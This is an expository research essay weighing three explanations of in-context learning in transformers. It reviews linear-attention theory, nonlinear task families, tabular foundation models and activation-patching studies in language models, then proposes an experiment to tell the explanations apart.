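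Cole and colleagues also prove that training tasks are diverse relative to all others if only multiples of the identity commute with every ratio W₁⁻¹W₂ of training tasks. Three randomly chosen matrices almost always satisfy this condition. For 10 × 10 matrices, three training tasks span only 3 of the task space's 100 dimensions, yet with long enough prompts the layer would solve tasks from the whole space.

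The layer succeeds on tasks outside the span because it has too few parameters to store the span. P and Q can rescale or mix the rows and columns of W, but they can't project onto an arbitrary three-dimensional set of matrices. The general-procedure view is right about this layer because the layer can't represent a more specific solution.

### A change in the inputs

A transformer can also fail on a familiar task when it gets a new kind of input. Zhang and colleagues work out the simplest case for one linear-attention layer. Doubling every input in the prompt also doubles the labels, so the average of y_i x_i becomes four times as large. The layer still multiplies this average by the same matrix A, so its prediction for any query is four times too big. Least squares would correct for the larger inputs.

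Training on prompts with varied input distributions doesn't teach a single layer to adapt to them. If λ is the variance of the inputs in some direction, the layer needs to multiply by 1/λ, which changes from prompt to prompt, but its multiplier is fixed. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which λ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The best fixed multiplier for long prompts is E[λ²]/E[λ³] = 2/6, so on average the layer predicts a third of the right answer. Cole and colleagues' bound for matrix tasks likewise contains a term for changes in the inputs that remains however much data is used.

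Larger networks do better but not perfectly. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks in 20 dimensions. Networks trained with one fixed input distribution handled moderate changes, but not an average variance four or nine times as large. Training with varied inputs helped, though the networks still did worse than least squares at nine times the variance. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also reports that varied training inputs make transformers more robust, including to inputs with four times the usual variance.

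In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the error of GPT-2 networks also jumped when test prompts were longer than training prompts, probably because the networks had never trained their encodings for the later positions. Claims about how a trained GPT-2 behaves as its prompt grows are therefore safe only up to the training length.

Failures on new inputs are not evidence for or against a stored task prior. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) compared a transformer with the Bayes-optimal predictor for its training tasks, changing either the weight vectors or the inputs. When the weight vectors changed, the two behaved alike, as expected if the prior causes the errors. When the inputs grew to three times their usual size, the transformer did badly, while the Bayes-optimal predictor was much less sensitive because it uses the inputs in the prompt. A transformer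 that fails on larger inputs may have learned the right prior but combine it with the examples using a rule that works only for inputs of the usual size.

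## Whether the result survives softmax attention and nonlinear tasks

Most of the exact results so far are for linear attention and tasks in which the label is a weighted sum of the inputs. Networks with softmax attention behave similarly on such tasks. In Takanami and colleagues' experiment, the error fell as the shared subspace shrank, and in Letey and colleagues' experiment, it varied with the alignment between training and test tasks. The shared structure is less obvious when the tasks are curves.

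### Dimension without a subspace

Suppose each task is a wave, sin ωx, with its own frequency ω between 1 and 10. Although one number identifies each task, the family spans infinitely many dimensions, because no finite set of fixed curves can produce all these waves as weighted sums. So there is no small subspace containing all the tasks for a network to store.

*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* deals with such families by counting balls. The distance between two tasks is the root-mean-square difference between their outputs over the inputs. A ball of radius ε contains every task within distance ε of its centre. The family has dimension k if the number of balls it takes to cover the family grows no faster than

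C · ε^(−k)

for some constant C. For the waves, halving ε roughly doubles the number of balls, so k = 1. If each wave also has its own height, halving ε roughly quadruples the number, so k = 2. For linear tasks with weight vectors of limited length in a shared subspace, k equals r, so the new definition agrees with the old one.

Smoothness alone doesn't give a family a finite dimension. For a typical class of smooth functions, the logarithm of the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the class grows as a power of 1/ε. If the exponent is one, halving ε squares the number of balls.

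The covering dimension k can be finite but very large. The paper's examples of suitable families include neural networks of a fixed size with bounded parameters, for which k could be in the millions. At the other extreme, a list of T tasks has dimension zero, because T balls of any radius can cover it. A low covering dimension therefore doesn't show whether a network has stored a continuous family or a list.

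### Comparing the prompt with reference functions

The paper then constructs a three-layer softmax transformer that exploits a low dimension. Its weights store the centres of the balls as reference functions h₁, h₂ and so on, each through its values at a grid of inputs. Given a prompt, the network approximates the following procedure:

1. For each reference function h, average y_i h(x_i) over the examples, to measure how well h matches the labels.
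2. Turn these matches into weights with a softmax. Ideally, the weight of h is proportional to exp(−M · distance²), where M is a large constant and the distance is between h and the new task.
3. Find the value of each reference function at the query by interpolating between nearby grid points, with a second softmax.
4. Output the weighted average of those values.

This is very close to the list predictor that Raventós and colleagues used. The paper presents the construction as support for the view that transformers store shared structure, but the network it describes stores that structure as a list of reference functions, with enough of them that every task in the family is within ε of one. For a five-dimensional family like the flats, a list that comes within 0.1 of every task needs on the order of 100,000 reference functions, whereas the table U has 100 entries.

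The matching in step 1 is also crude, because the average of y_i h(x_i) fluctuates from prompt to prompt even when the labels are clean, just as the average in one layer of linear attention does.

A finer set of reference functions comes closer to the new task, but the network then needs more examples to tell neighbouring references apart. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the squared error of the construction is about ε² + ε^(−4)/n. The best compromise is ε = n^(−1/6), which makes both terms n^(−1/3). Adding the cost of learning from T training prompts, each with a new task, gives the paper's main bound:

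n^(−1/3) + (n²/T)^(2/(q+2)), with q = k + 3 · (input dimension)/α

Here α, between 0 and 1, measures how smooth the functions are. The dimensions appear only in the training term, so given enough training prompts, the dimensions no longer affect how fast the error falls as the prompt gets longer.

This guarantee is rather weak. Halving the prompt term takes eight times as many examples. Methods that learn each task separately have an error of about n^(−2α/(2α + input dimension)). With α = 1, that shrinks at least as fast as the prompt term's n^(−1/3) when the inputs have four or fewer dimensions. The training term shrinks even more slowly. For a two-dimensional family of functions of five variables, q is 17, and halving the term takes about 700 times as many training prompts. These bounds also assume clean labels, but the true error may be much lower than the bounds.

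The bound applies to whichever network of that design fits the training prompts best, and gradient descent may not find that network.

### Quadratic functions of five variables

The paper's experiment is more persuasive than its bound. The tasks are quadratic functions of five variables, which have 21 coefficients: one constant, five for the variables and fifteen for their squares and products. One transformer trained on the whole 21-dimensional family, and another trained on a two-dimensional subspace without being told which one. The table compares their squared errors on test prompts from that subspace with those of ridge regression on all 21 coefficients.

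| Examples in the prompt | Trained on the hidden family | Trained on all 21 dimensions | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.667 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.500 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.017 | 0.355 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.267 | 0.038 |

With four examples, the network that had learned the family had about one-ninth the error of either alternative. Ridge regression needed 20 examples to do better than that network did with four. As in Lu and Yu's experiment, the network's parameters must have supplied the information that the four examples lacked.

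The network used that information imperfectly. If the labels were clean, as in the paper's theory, two examples would almost always determine two unknowns exactly. But the network's error was still 0.016 after 20 examples and had nearly stopped falling. Ridge regression was catching up quickly, and would be nearly exact with 21 clean examples and a tiny penalty.

The network trained on all 21 dimensions is a poor baseline for the longer prompts. It matched ridge regression at four and eight examples, but at 20 its error was seven times that of ridge regression. It had not learned regression on the full family very well, which explains part of its gap to the other network, so ridge regression is the fairer baseline.

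Like Kwon and colleagues' cosines, these tasks are linear in their coefficients, so the hidden family is an ordinary subspace. The experiment shows that a transformer can benefit from a shared subspace when it also has to form the squares and products itself. It doesn't test a family like the waves, which has a low covering dimension but doesn't fit in a small subspace. Because the subspace here has only two dimensions, a dense list of training tasks would also explain the result, as it would in Lu and Yu's experiment with r = 2.

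### A shared subspace of directions

Two years earlier, Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context*, had proved a result for a family that is curved in both senses. In their tasks,

y = σ(β·x) + noise

where β is a direction and σ is a polynomial. The rent of a flat might depend in this way on a single quality score, rising steeply at first and then levelling off. Each city has its own direction and its own curve, but all the directions lie in a shared r-dimensional subspace.

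Any method that has only the prompt needs at least about d examples to find β. Oko and colleagues prove that the number of examples a trained transformer needs depends on r and the degree of σ but not on d. The number of training tasks grows as a power of d, so here too the data needed to find the subspace comes from training.

Unlike the theory of reference functions, this proof covers training by gradient descent, although in an idealised form. The network passes the inputs through an MLP and then applies linear attention. A single large gradient step turns the MLP's weight vectors towards the shared subspace. A second stage fits the attention layer, which is a convex problem. The trained attention layer estimates a polynomial in the subspace's r coordinates by averaging products of labels and features. A polynomial of degree four has 495 coefficients in eight variables and 814,385 in 64,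 so discarding the directions outside the subspace can leave far fewer coefficients to estimate.

The proof requires r to be at most about √d. It also excludes curves with a linear part, because the first gradient step might then pick out one direction instead of the whole subspace.

Oko and colleagues also trained a 12-layer GPT-2, which has softmax attention, on curves of degree four. With r fixed at 8, its error at each prompt length hardly changed as d went from 16 to 32 to 64. With d fixed, it needed more examples as r rose from 2 to 8. In a similar test with r = 8, it needed fewer examples than kernel ridge regression or a small neural network fitted to each prompt, both of which got worse as d increased. Lu and Yu never varied d, so this is better evidence than theirs that the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the full dimension d. However, the shared subspace consisted of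 the first r coordinates, which made the problem easier because the network only had to learn which inputs to ignore.

### Learning the direction from the prompt

In the GPT-2 experiment with r = 8, nine numbers determine a task: seven for the direction and two for the curve. Estimating 495 coefficients to find them is wasteful. A better method would first find β from the prompt and then fit a curve along that direction. Researchers call this feature learning at inference time, and *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning* (Nishikawa, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied how a transformer can do it.

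Softmax helps here. Take y = z³ − 3z with z = β·x. For Gaussian inputs the average of y·z is zero, so averaging y_i x_i gives no information about β. The average of y³·z is 324, so the cube of the label reveals the direction of β. Linear attention multiplies only by the label itself. In Nishikawa and colleagues' network the label is part of the softmax score, so it is exponentiated, and the expansion of the exponential contains every power of the label. Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025), in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, explain that the attention layer then computes roughly β·x, or its square if the curve is symmetric about zero, whatever the degree of the curve.

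The same expansion also leaves unwanted higher powers of β·x in the output, which cause an error that longer prompts don't remove. Kuwataka and Suzuki remove this error by training on the prompt itself. They add a small correction to the attention matrix, adjust that correction until it points along β, and refit the MLP to the curve. They prove that the error then approaches the noise level as the prompt and the network grow. The required number of examples still depends on r and not on d, and its exponent no longer grows with the degree. However, this procedure changes the parameters for every prompt, so it is not in-context learning in the usual sense. It still relies on the earlier training to find the shared subspace.

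Softmax attention lets a network extract information that linear attention misses, but the two may still be closer in practice than this suggests. *Ghost in the Kernel* (Liu and Zhou, 2026) found that the eigenvalues of attention weight products in language models fall off quickly, and proved that linear attention can imitate softmax attention efficiently when they do. But the linear attention in that proof first passes the inputs through a nonlinear feature map, so the one-matrix results don't automatically carry over.

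Tasks can also share a curve instead of a subspace. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* studies tasks whose directions β fill all d dimensions but which all have the same curve σ. It compares two one-layer networks. The first expands the inputs into fixed polynomial features before linear attention, and needs on the order of d^j examples to recover the degree-j part of the curve. The second applies attention to the raw inputs and passes the result through a learned curve. It needs only on the order of d examples to recover the whole function, because its parameters already hold the curve and attention only has to estimate β·x.

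With d = 32, 24 training tasks and 1,024 examples per prompt, the network with the learned curve had an error of 0.354 on new tasks, compared with 0.657 for the network with fixed features. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. The network with fixed features did slightly better on the training tasks, at 0.037 against 0.046. Like the sparsity in Garg and colleagues' experiment, the shared curve is a learned prior that doesn't involve a subspace.

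Both rival explanations remain when the tasks are nonlinear. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan) shows that a deep transformer can spread a regression on nonlinear features over its layers, improving one block of coefficients at a time. This general procedure could work even if the tasks share no structure beyond those features. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) finds feature learning at inference in Mamba, a state-space model, so such learning does not require attention.

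### Models for tables

Some practical systems also train on tasks drawn from a prior that their designers choose. The best known is TabPFN, a transformer that takes a table of labelled rows as its prompt and predicts the labels of further rows without changing its parameters. According to *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), TabPFN learns only from synthetic datasets that a program generates from random causal models. In these models, some variables determine others through randomly chosen functions.

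The latest version, TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026), accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns, whereas the first version was limited to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that members of the model family rank first on seven benchmarks. On one of them, TabArena, the best member beat the strongest conventional model on 96 per cent of the data splits.

This success shows that something a network learns from artificial tables helps with real ones. It is harder to tell whether the network learns a prior, because a good general procedure could also do well on a table with thousands of labelled rows. The cleanest test would change only the prior. Prior Labs tuned the prior towards wide tables, grouped data and categories with many values, and the model improved on all three. But the same release also doubled the width of the main transformer and changed how the network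 encodes each cell, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the prior.

TabPFN-3.5 still trails carefully tuned conventional networks on a benchmark called BeyondArena when the test rows come from a later period or from a new group, such as a different hospital. A learned prior would fail this way if the synthetic tables it was trained on rarely contained such shifts. But the temporal and grouped datasets also tend to be large, and TabPFN-3.5 matches the best rivals on tables of up to 100,000 rows, so the gap may be due to table size instead.

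*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that a half-depth version of TabPFN-3 scored 0.841 on a diabetes dataset, while the full network scored 0.842. The scores were about as close on seven other medical datasets. This makes it less likely that the network relies on a long iterative algorithm for ordinary tables, but it doesn't show whether the network uses a stored prior, because a short algorithm could work with or without one.

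In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) tested the Bayesian interpretation more directly. Their transformers generated samples from the posterior, the distribution of possible answers given the data, for standard statistical models. On real datasets, these samples were about as good as those from established methods that compute the posterior separately for each dataset. The posterior depends on the prior, so a close match suggests that the network has learned the prior, at least when there is too little data to outweigh it.

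None of this points to a low-dimensional prior. Prior Labs doesn't measure the dimension of what TabPFN has learned, and benchmark rankings can't reveal it. Designers have generally made their priors more varied. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes the priors of TabPFN-2.5 and TabPFN-3 as enriched versions of the causal models behind TabPFNv2, and *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a rival, Mitra, whose prior mixes causal models with ensembles of decision trees. A random causal model with many variables has many parameters, so the covering dimension of such a family is probably large. TabPFN's prior looks more like a broad one that suits many tables than a small set of shared coordinates whose values differ between tables.

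### Solvers for differential equations

An in-context solver for differential equations receives examples of inputs and solutions for an equation it doesn't know, and must predict the solution for a new input. The input might be the heat supplied at each point of a rod, and the solution the resulting temperatures. If the rod has conductivity a and loses heat at a rate b, the temperature u satisfies

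−a u″ + b u = f

where f is the heat supplied. On a grid of 100 points, solving this equation means multiplying f by a 100-by-100 matrix, (aL + bI)⁻¹, where L is a fixed matrix that approximates −u″.

Two numbers, a and b, determine the task, so the covering dimension is 2. But a and b enter through an inverse, and the resulting matrices span 100 dimensions. The family is low-dimensional and curved, like the waves, and a network that stored only its span would miss most of the structure. Good predictions from a short prompt would not show whether a solver had stored the curved family or only its span, because one clean example contains 100 temperatures, which is generally enough to determine all 100 coordinates of the span. Noisy examples would be a better test, because averaging out noise is much easier with two unknowns than with 100.

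Some theory covers low-dimensional families of this kind. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* cites a 2026 error bound by Cole, Wang and colleagues for in-context operator learning, in which a task maps one function or distribution to another. The bound depends on the intrinsic dimension of the task family, so it indicates how much a low dimension could help, but not whether a trained solver has learned the low-dimensional structure.

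A solver trained only on uniform rods could fail on a rod whose conductivity varies along its length. The matrices for uniform rods are all diagonal in suitable coordinates, and Cole and colleagues' work on linear systems showed that a layer can fit every diagonal task perfectly and still give wrong answers on other tasks.

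## Whether it explains in-context learning in large language models

Given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", a large language model answers "Lima". It may need only two examples because it has learned what its tasks have in common. This explanation holds only if the tasks in people's prompts share a compact structure, the model represents that structure, and its success on new tasks depends on the representation. In the regression experiments, researchers built in the shared structure and could test the other two conditions by comparing errors. Nobody knows the task prior of a language model, so each condition needs separate evidence.

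### What the regression models leave out

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some set of transformer weights performs gradient descent on the examples in a prompt from the claim that ordinary training on text produces such weights. Most of the evidence supports only the first claim, because it comes from weights set by hand or from networks trained on the same kind of prompt used to test them. Language models learn to predict the next word of ordinary text, little of which looks like those prompts.

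They then looked for signs of gradient descent in real models. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, but reordering eight examples changed the output probabilities of LLaMA-7B. The hand-built weights also need key and query matrices that are more than 99.99 per cent zeros, a far higher share than in LLaMA. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

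The argument from order is sound, but it applies more widely than they suggest. Ridge regression and the list predictor also ignore the order of the examples, so the result is evidence against the exact form of all three views. It is still consistent with a procedure that updates its estimate after each example. The argument from zeros is weaker, because rotating the coordinates of the activations would make the zeros nonzero without changing the computation.

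Text prompts also contain more clues to the task than regression prompts, where only the examples identify it. The words "France" and "Paris" nearly identify the relation by themselves, and an instruction can replace the examples altogether. Tong and colleagues add that it matters whether training ever paired the instruction with the intended task, and whether one instruction covers the whole prompt or each example has its own. A task such as naming capitals also has no obvious d, so the best evidence for a stored prior in small models, success with fewer than d examples, has no direct counterpart for such tasks.

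### A subspace for 34 factual relations

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for the shared subspace inside the model instead. They used 34 factual relations, such as country to capital, and tested Llama-3-8B on 90 queries for each. The method, called activation patching, works as follows:

1. Write a prompt with 12 examples of one relation and a query, and a corrupted version of it, for instance with the labels shuffled.
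2. Run the model on both and record its activation at the query's last token after layer 30 of 32. This activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers, which each layer reads and adds to.
3. In the corrupted run, replace only the part of the vector that lies in a chosen subspace with the same part from the intact run, and let the last layers finish.

They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, at layer 27. The table gives the share of correct answers.

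| What they copied into the corrupted run | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 32.5% |
| The chosen subspace (73 of 4,096 dimensions; 45 of 3,584) | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Everything outside it | 40.0% | 21.0% |
| The whole activation | 65.5% | 57.0% |
| (The intact prompt itself) | 66.0% | 57.0% |

In Llama, fewer than 2 per cent of the dimensions restored 79 per cent of the lost accuracy. The paper describes the 40 per cent baseline in one place as the accuracy with a corrupted prompt and in another as the accuracy with a prompt without examples. Either way, the model answered many of the queries correctly without useful examples.

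In a second experiment, they took an entity that appears in two relations and copied its activation from a prompt for one relation into a prompt for the other. Copying the whole activation made the model answer according to the new relation in 76 per cent of cases in one direction and 64 per cent in the other. When they copied only a subspace, the effect depended on which subspace they chose rather than on its dimension. The chosen subspace produced the effect in 58.8 per cent of cases, compared with 2.3 per cent for a random subspace of the same dimension, 3.3 per cent for one of that dimension fitted to an unrelated task, and 2.5 per cent with no copying.

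The theory behind the experiment is less helpful. Tang and colleagues assume weight vectors of the form w = Uv, as in the flats example, and prove that a ridge regression prediction splits into an estimate of the r shared coordinates and a remainder they call leakage. But the prediction comes from ordinary ridge regression on all d dimensions, which has no stored information about the subspace. For the flats, with eight clean examples and a tiny penalty, the estimate of the five coordinates is exact and leakage accounts for the entire 60 per cent error. The theorem therefore doesn't show that even ridge regression benefits from the shared structure. Tang and colleagues present the link to transformers as a hypothesis.

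### The task or the answer

The main problem is how they chose the subspace. They paired each intact prompt's activation with the output vector of the correct answer's first token, the vector the model uses to score that token. They then kept enough of the directions in which activations and answers varied together to cover 98 per cent of the shared variation. This selects directions that predict the answer at a layer where the model has almost finished computing it. Copying the answer "Lima" from one run to another would therefore raise accuracy just as well as copying the task "name the capital". The swap experiment has the same weakness, because the copied activation comes from a run in which the model was about to give the other relation's answer for the same entity.

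The number of dimensions suggests that the subspace contains answers. If each relation had one fixed activation, 34 relations would span at most 34 dimensions. The remaining dimensions, at least 39, must distinguish prompts within a relation, and the obvious difference between those prompts is the answer. Tang and colleagues also tested a task in which the model had to infer from the examples whether to translate English words into French or Spanish. Two tasks differ along a single direction, but the same method selected 92 dimensions. Copying them restored only 40 per cent of the lost accuracy, although in the swap experiment it changed the output language about two-thirds of the time.

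It is also doubtful whether 73 dimensions count as compact. They are few compared with 4,096, but they outnumber the tasks. In the flats example, five coordinates serve any number of cities. To show that relations share structure in this sense, one would have to add relations and see whether the number of dimensions levels off. Tang and colleagues varied the number of examples per prompt and the number of prompts used to fit the subspace, and the dimension stayed between 61 and 74, but they report no such test with more relations. The result for the unrelated task is awkward too. If relations shared a subspace, directions fitted to other relations should have worked at least partly. (A single unrelated task might cover too little of the shared subspace to show this.)

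Their remaining tests don't settle the question. When they rewrote a prompt in three formats, the activations had a cosine similarity of 0.98 inside the subspace and 0.79 outside it. But the answer also stayed the same, which could explain the similarity. In another test, they measured how 12 examples change the activation, then added parts of that change to a run without examples. Accuracy was about 66 per cent with the part inside the subspace, 58 per cent with the part outside it, and 75 per cent with the full prompt. If the baseline was again about 40 per cent, the directions outside the subspace supplied about half of the benefit, which is hard to reconcile with their having no effect in the main experiment.

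This kind of experiment also faces a general objection. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that copying a subspace can change a model's output even if the model never uses that subspace. For example, suppose a network has three hidden units that hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output is x, and the first unit has no effect on it. If the network runs on x = 1, and only the component along the diagonal between the first two units is copied in from a run on x = 5, the hidden units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output becomes 5. The network therefore seems to use the diagonal to carry the input, though neither of the first two units normally contributes to the output.

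Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Replacing one direction in the hidden units of an MLP layer removed 47 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name in a sentence, but replacing all the hidden units slightly strengthened it. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion also rules out explanations that everyone would accept. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

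This objection to Tang and colleagues' result is weaker than the one about answers. They copied parts of the main activation that runs through all the layers, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. Copying the whole activation also worked better than copying the subspace, unlike in the GPT-2 example. The directions probably do affect the model's output, but what they represent is in doubt.

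### Task vectors and function vectors

An older method avoids copying the answer. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models a few examples followed by a dummy query, such as "apple → red, lime → green, plum →", and recorded a middle layer's activation at the last arrow. They then inserted this activation, which they call a task vector, into a run whose only input was "corn →". The task vector can't contain the answer "yellow" because the prompt it came from didn't include "corn". Across 18 tasks and seven models with up to 30 billion parameters, this preserved 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy achieved with normal prompts, compared with 10 to 20 per cent without the task vector.

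The task vector also usually overrode conflicting examples in the prompt. When the examples showed how to name the next letter but the inserted vector came from a prompt that showed how to capitalise letters, the model capitalised the letter 77 per cent of the time.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the effect to a few attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, which also removes any particular answer, and added up the averages of the most influential heads. GPT-J needed only ten heads. Adding the sum to the activation about a third of the way through the network raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, and that of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. (These figures cover only queries that the models answered correctly when they had ten examples.)

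The layers where these effects occur are another reason to doubt Tang and colleagues' interpretation. Function vectors work best in early and middle layers and lose most of their effect in late ones. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, copying the activation did almost nothing before layer 15 and worked well only after layer 21. This suggests that they were mostly copying the result of applying the task, though the methods differ too much for a firm conclusion.

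Language models therefore form a compact representation of the current task, separate from the answer. But this doesn't show that the tasks share a subspace. The selection view would also predict a single vector for each task if the model had learned every task in training, and it almost certainly had learned to name capitals and translate French. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) adds that such experiments don't by themselves distinguish a fixed direction for a task from an operation that depends on the input.

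Todd and colleagues also found that adding function vectors together can, to some extent, make a model perform combined tasks. This is the closest parallel in a language model to Kwon and colleagues' networks, which solved new tasks within the span of their training tasks. The parallel is loose because a combined task such as giving a country's capital in upper case applies one function after another, rather than taking a weighted sum of the two.

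Language models also combine examples much as linear attention does. According to *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, each example contributes a small signal about the task, and the model roughly adds these signals. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples. The one-matrix formula also starts from a sum over examples, but it weights them equally, whereas language models give more weight to examples that make the task clear.

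*Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) reports that linear transformers can project examples onto the main directions of variation in the current prompt. Low-dimensional activations could therefore reflect a structure that the network computes from each prompt, rather than a subspace it stored in training.

### Tasks that vary continuously

The shared-prior view predicts that related tasks have related representations, with as many coordinates as the tasks have free parameters. Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues tested this on tasks of the form "add k", where one number defines the task (*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, 2025). The task vectors for different values of k lay almost exactly on a line, in order of k, and moving a task vector along the line made the network add intermediate amounts. In tasks with points moving around circles of varying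 radius, two dimensions accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variation in the task vectors.

This is what we would expect from a stored one-parameter family, but these transformers had only two layers and were trained only on those tasks. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the same family in Llama-3-8B and traced the model's ability to learn k from examples to three attention heads. Their result suggests that the findings from small transformers may also apply to a real language model, although Llama had seen plenty of addition in training.

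Hong and colleagues gave Gemma-2-27B prompts that require two steps, such as finding a city's country and then that country's capital. They copied the output of two attention heads from a prompt for the calling code of a university's country into a prompt for the capital of a city's country. In at least 73 per cent of cases, the capital of the university's country then ranked among the model's ten most likely answers, up from a rank in the hundreds or thousands. The heads' output must have carried the country, because answering the first prompt didn't require its capital. This is good evidence that the model combines familiar steps, which is how Tong and colleagues explain success on tasks that never occurred whole in training. Such a model could solve many new tasks without a low-dimensional prior over them.

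### Recognising a task and learning one

To support any of the three views, an experiment has to use tasks that the model could not simply have recognised. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognition from learning on 16 classification datasets by changing the labels in the examples:

- With correct labels, the model could both recognise the task and learn from the examples.
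- With random labels, such as "negative" after a glowing film review, it could only recognise the task.
- With arbitrary symbols in place of the labels, matched consistently to the classes, it had to learn which symbol went with which class.

With random labels, accuracy stayed above chance but hardly changed with more examples or larger models. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 percentage points with eight examples. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models did badly, but accuracy rose steeply with model size. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with symbols as with correct labels.

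So large models aren't limited to recognising a task from its subject and labels. But the new part of the task is small. A model that can already tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones only has to learn which is "0" and which is "1". On harder problems, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, accuracy with symbols rose more slowly. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that recognition and learning compete during training, which suggests that they are distinct.

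*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* provides more direct evidence. In its small regression transformer, removing the directions that represent the main training tasks erased 84 per cent of the benefit of examples on those tasks and did not hurt performance on new ones. Removing a second set of directions erased 85 per cent of the benefit on new tasks and 3 per cent on the main ones. The paper then tested 12 pretrained language models on familiar word tasks and unnatural variants that altered the input word or the answer. In 11 of them, activations for the variants stayed nearly perpendicular to those for the familiar tasks.

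If language models solve new tasks using directions that familiar tasks don't use, a subspace fitted to familiar tasks can't explain their success. But the study didn't intervene on the language models, so it doesn't show that they use such directions. A near-perpendicular result is also easy to get by chance, because three task vectors define a plane, and almost any unrelated vector in a space of several thousand dimensions is nearly perpendicular to it.

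Two tests from February 2026 used material designed to be new to the models. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 tasks that depend on knowledge supplied in the prompt and absent from training. The best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent, though newer models have since overtaken it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues gave models new meanings defined only in the prompt. Open models often represented these meanings in their activations but struggled to use them, and the leading reasoning models of the time were also unreliable. So finding a subspace that represents a new task does not show that the model can perform it.

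Neither test varied what the new tasks had in common with earlier ones, so neither shows whether success depends on shared structure. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses stricter interventions on Llama-3.1 70B. It tests the effects of removing a subspace and of keeping only that subspace, and compares them with the effects of doing the same to random subspaces. But its tasks include antonyms and capitals, which the model had already learned.

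### An experiment to separate the three views

A decisive experiment needs a task prior that the experimenter controls. One way to get this is to continue training two copies of an open language model on ordinary text mixed with a small share of new documents. Each document would describe invented objects by twenty numerical attributes with made-up names, and report the scores that an invented assessor gave them. Each assessor is a task with its own weight vector. The first copy would train on 200 assessors whose weight vectors lie in a randomly chosen five-dimensional subspace. The second would train on 200 assessors whose weight vectors have the same average length but vary in all twenty dimensions.

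The documents should be running prose, so that the model doesn't train on the test format. The test prompts would list objects and scores from assessors absent from both copies' training data. The next table gives the errors and the kind of task vectors that each view predicts for the first copy, with errors as a share of the weight vector's squared length.

| Test | Selects a trained assessor | Stores the shared subspace | Learns a general procedure |
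|---|---|---|---|
| New assessor from the subspace, 8 examples | About 20% | Near 0 | About 60% |
| Assessor from all 20 directions, 40 examples | At least 75% | At least 75% | Near 0 |
| Task vectors for assessors from all 20 directions | Cluster at those of trained assessors | Vary continuously in 5 dimensions | Vary in 20 dimensions |

The 20 per cent is roughly the distance from a new weight vector to the nearest of 200 trained ones in five dimensions. The second copy should have an error of about 60 per cent in the first row whether it has stored its prior or learned least squares, so a large gap between the copies would show that shared structure caused the gap. The experimenter should record the task vectors in a middle layer, with a dummy object as the query, so that the vectors can't contain the score.

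The experimenter could then intervene to test whether the model uses the subspace. They would use the trained assessors to work out how the five coordinates map to a task vector, construct the vector for a combination that no assessor had, and insert it into a prompt without examples. If the model has stored and uses the subspace, its scores should follow the new combination. If it only selects among the trained assessors, its scores should follow the nearest one. Removing the five directions should ruin the model's performance on new assessors but leave its knowledge of capitals intact, while removing five random directions should harm neither.

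This would show whether a large language model can learn a shared prior from text, but not whether its existing abilities arose that way. The best available test of that is a stricter version of Tang and colleagues' experiment. It would use dummy queries, fit the subspace to some relations and test it on others, and increase the number of relations to see whether the subspace's dimension levels off. The held-out relations would also have to be new to the model. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) proposes substitution ciphers as a way to measure learning in context. These could help because a random key chosen after training can't have appeared in the training text.
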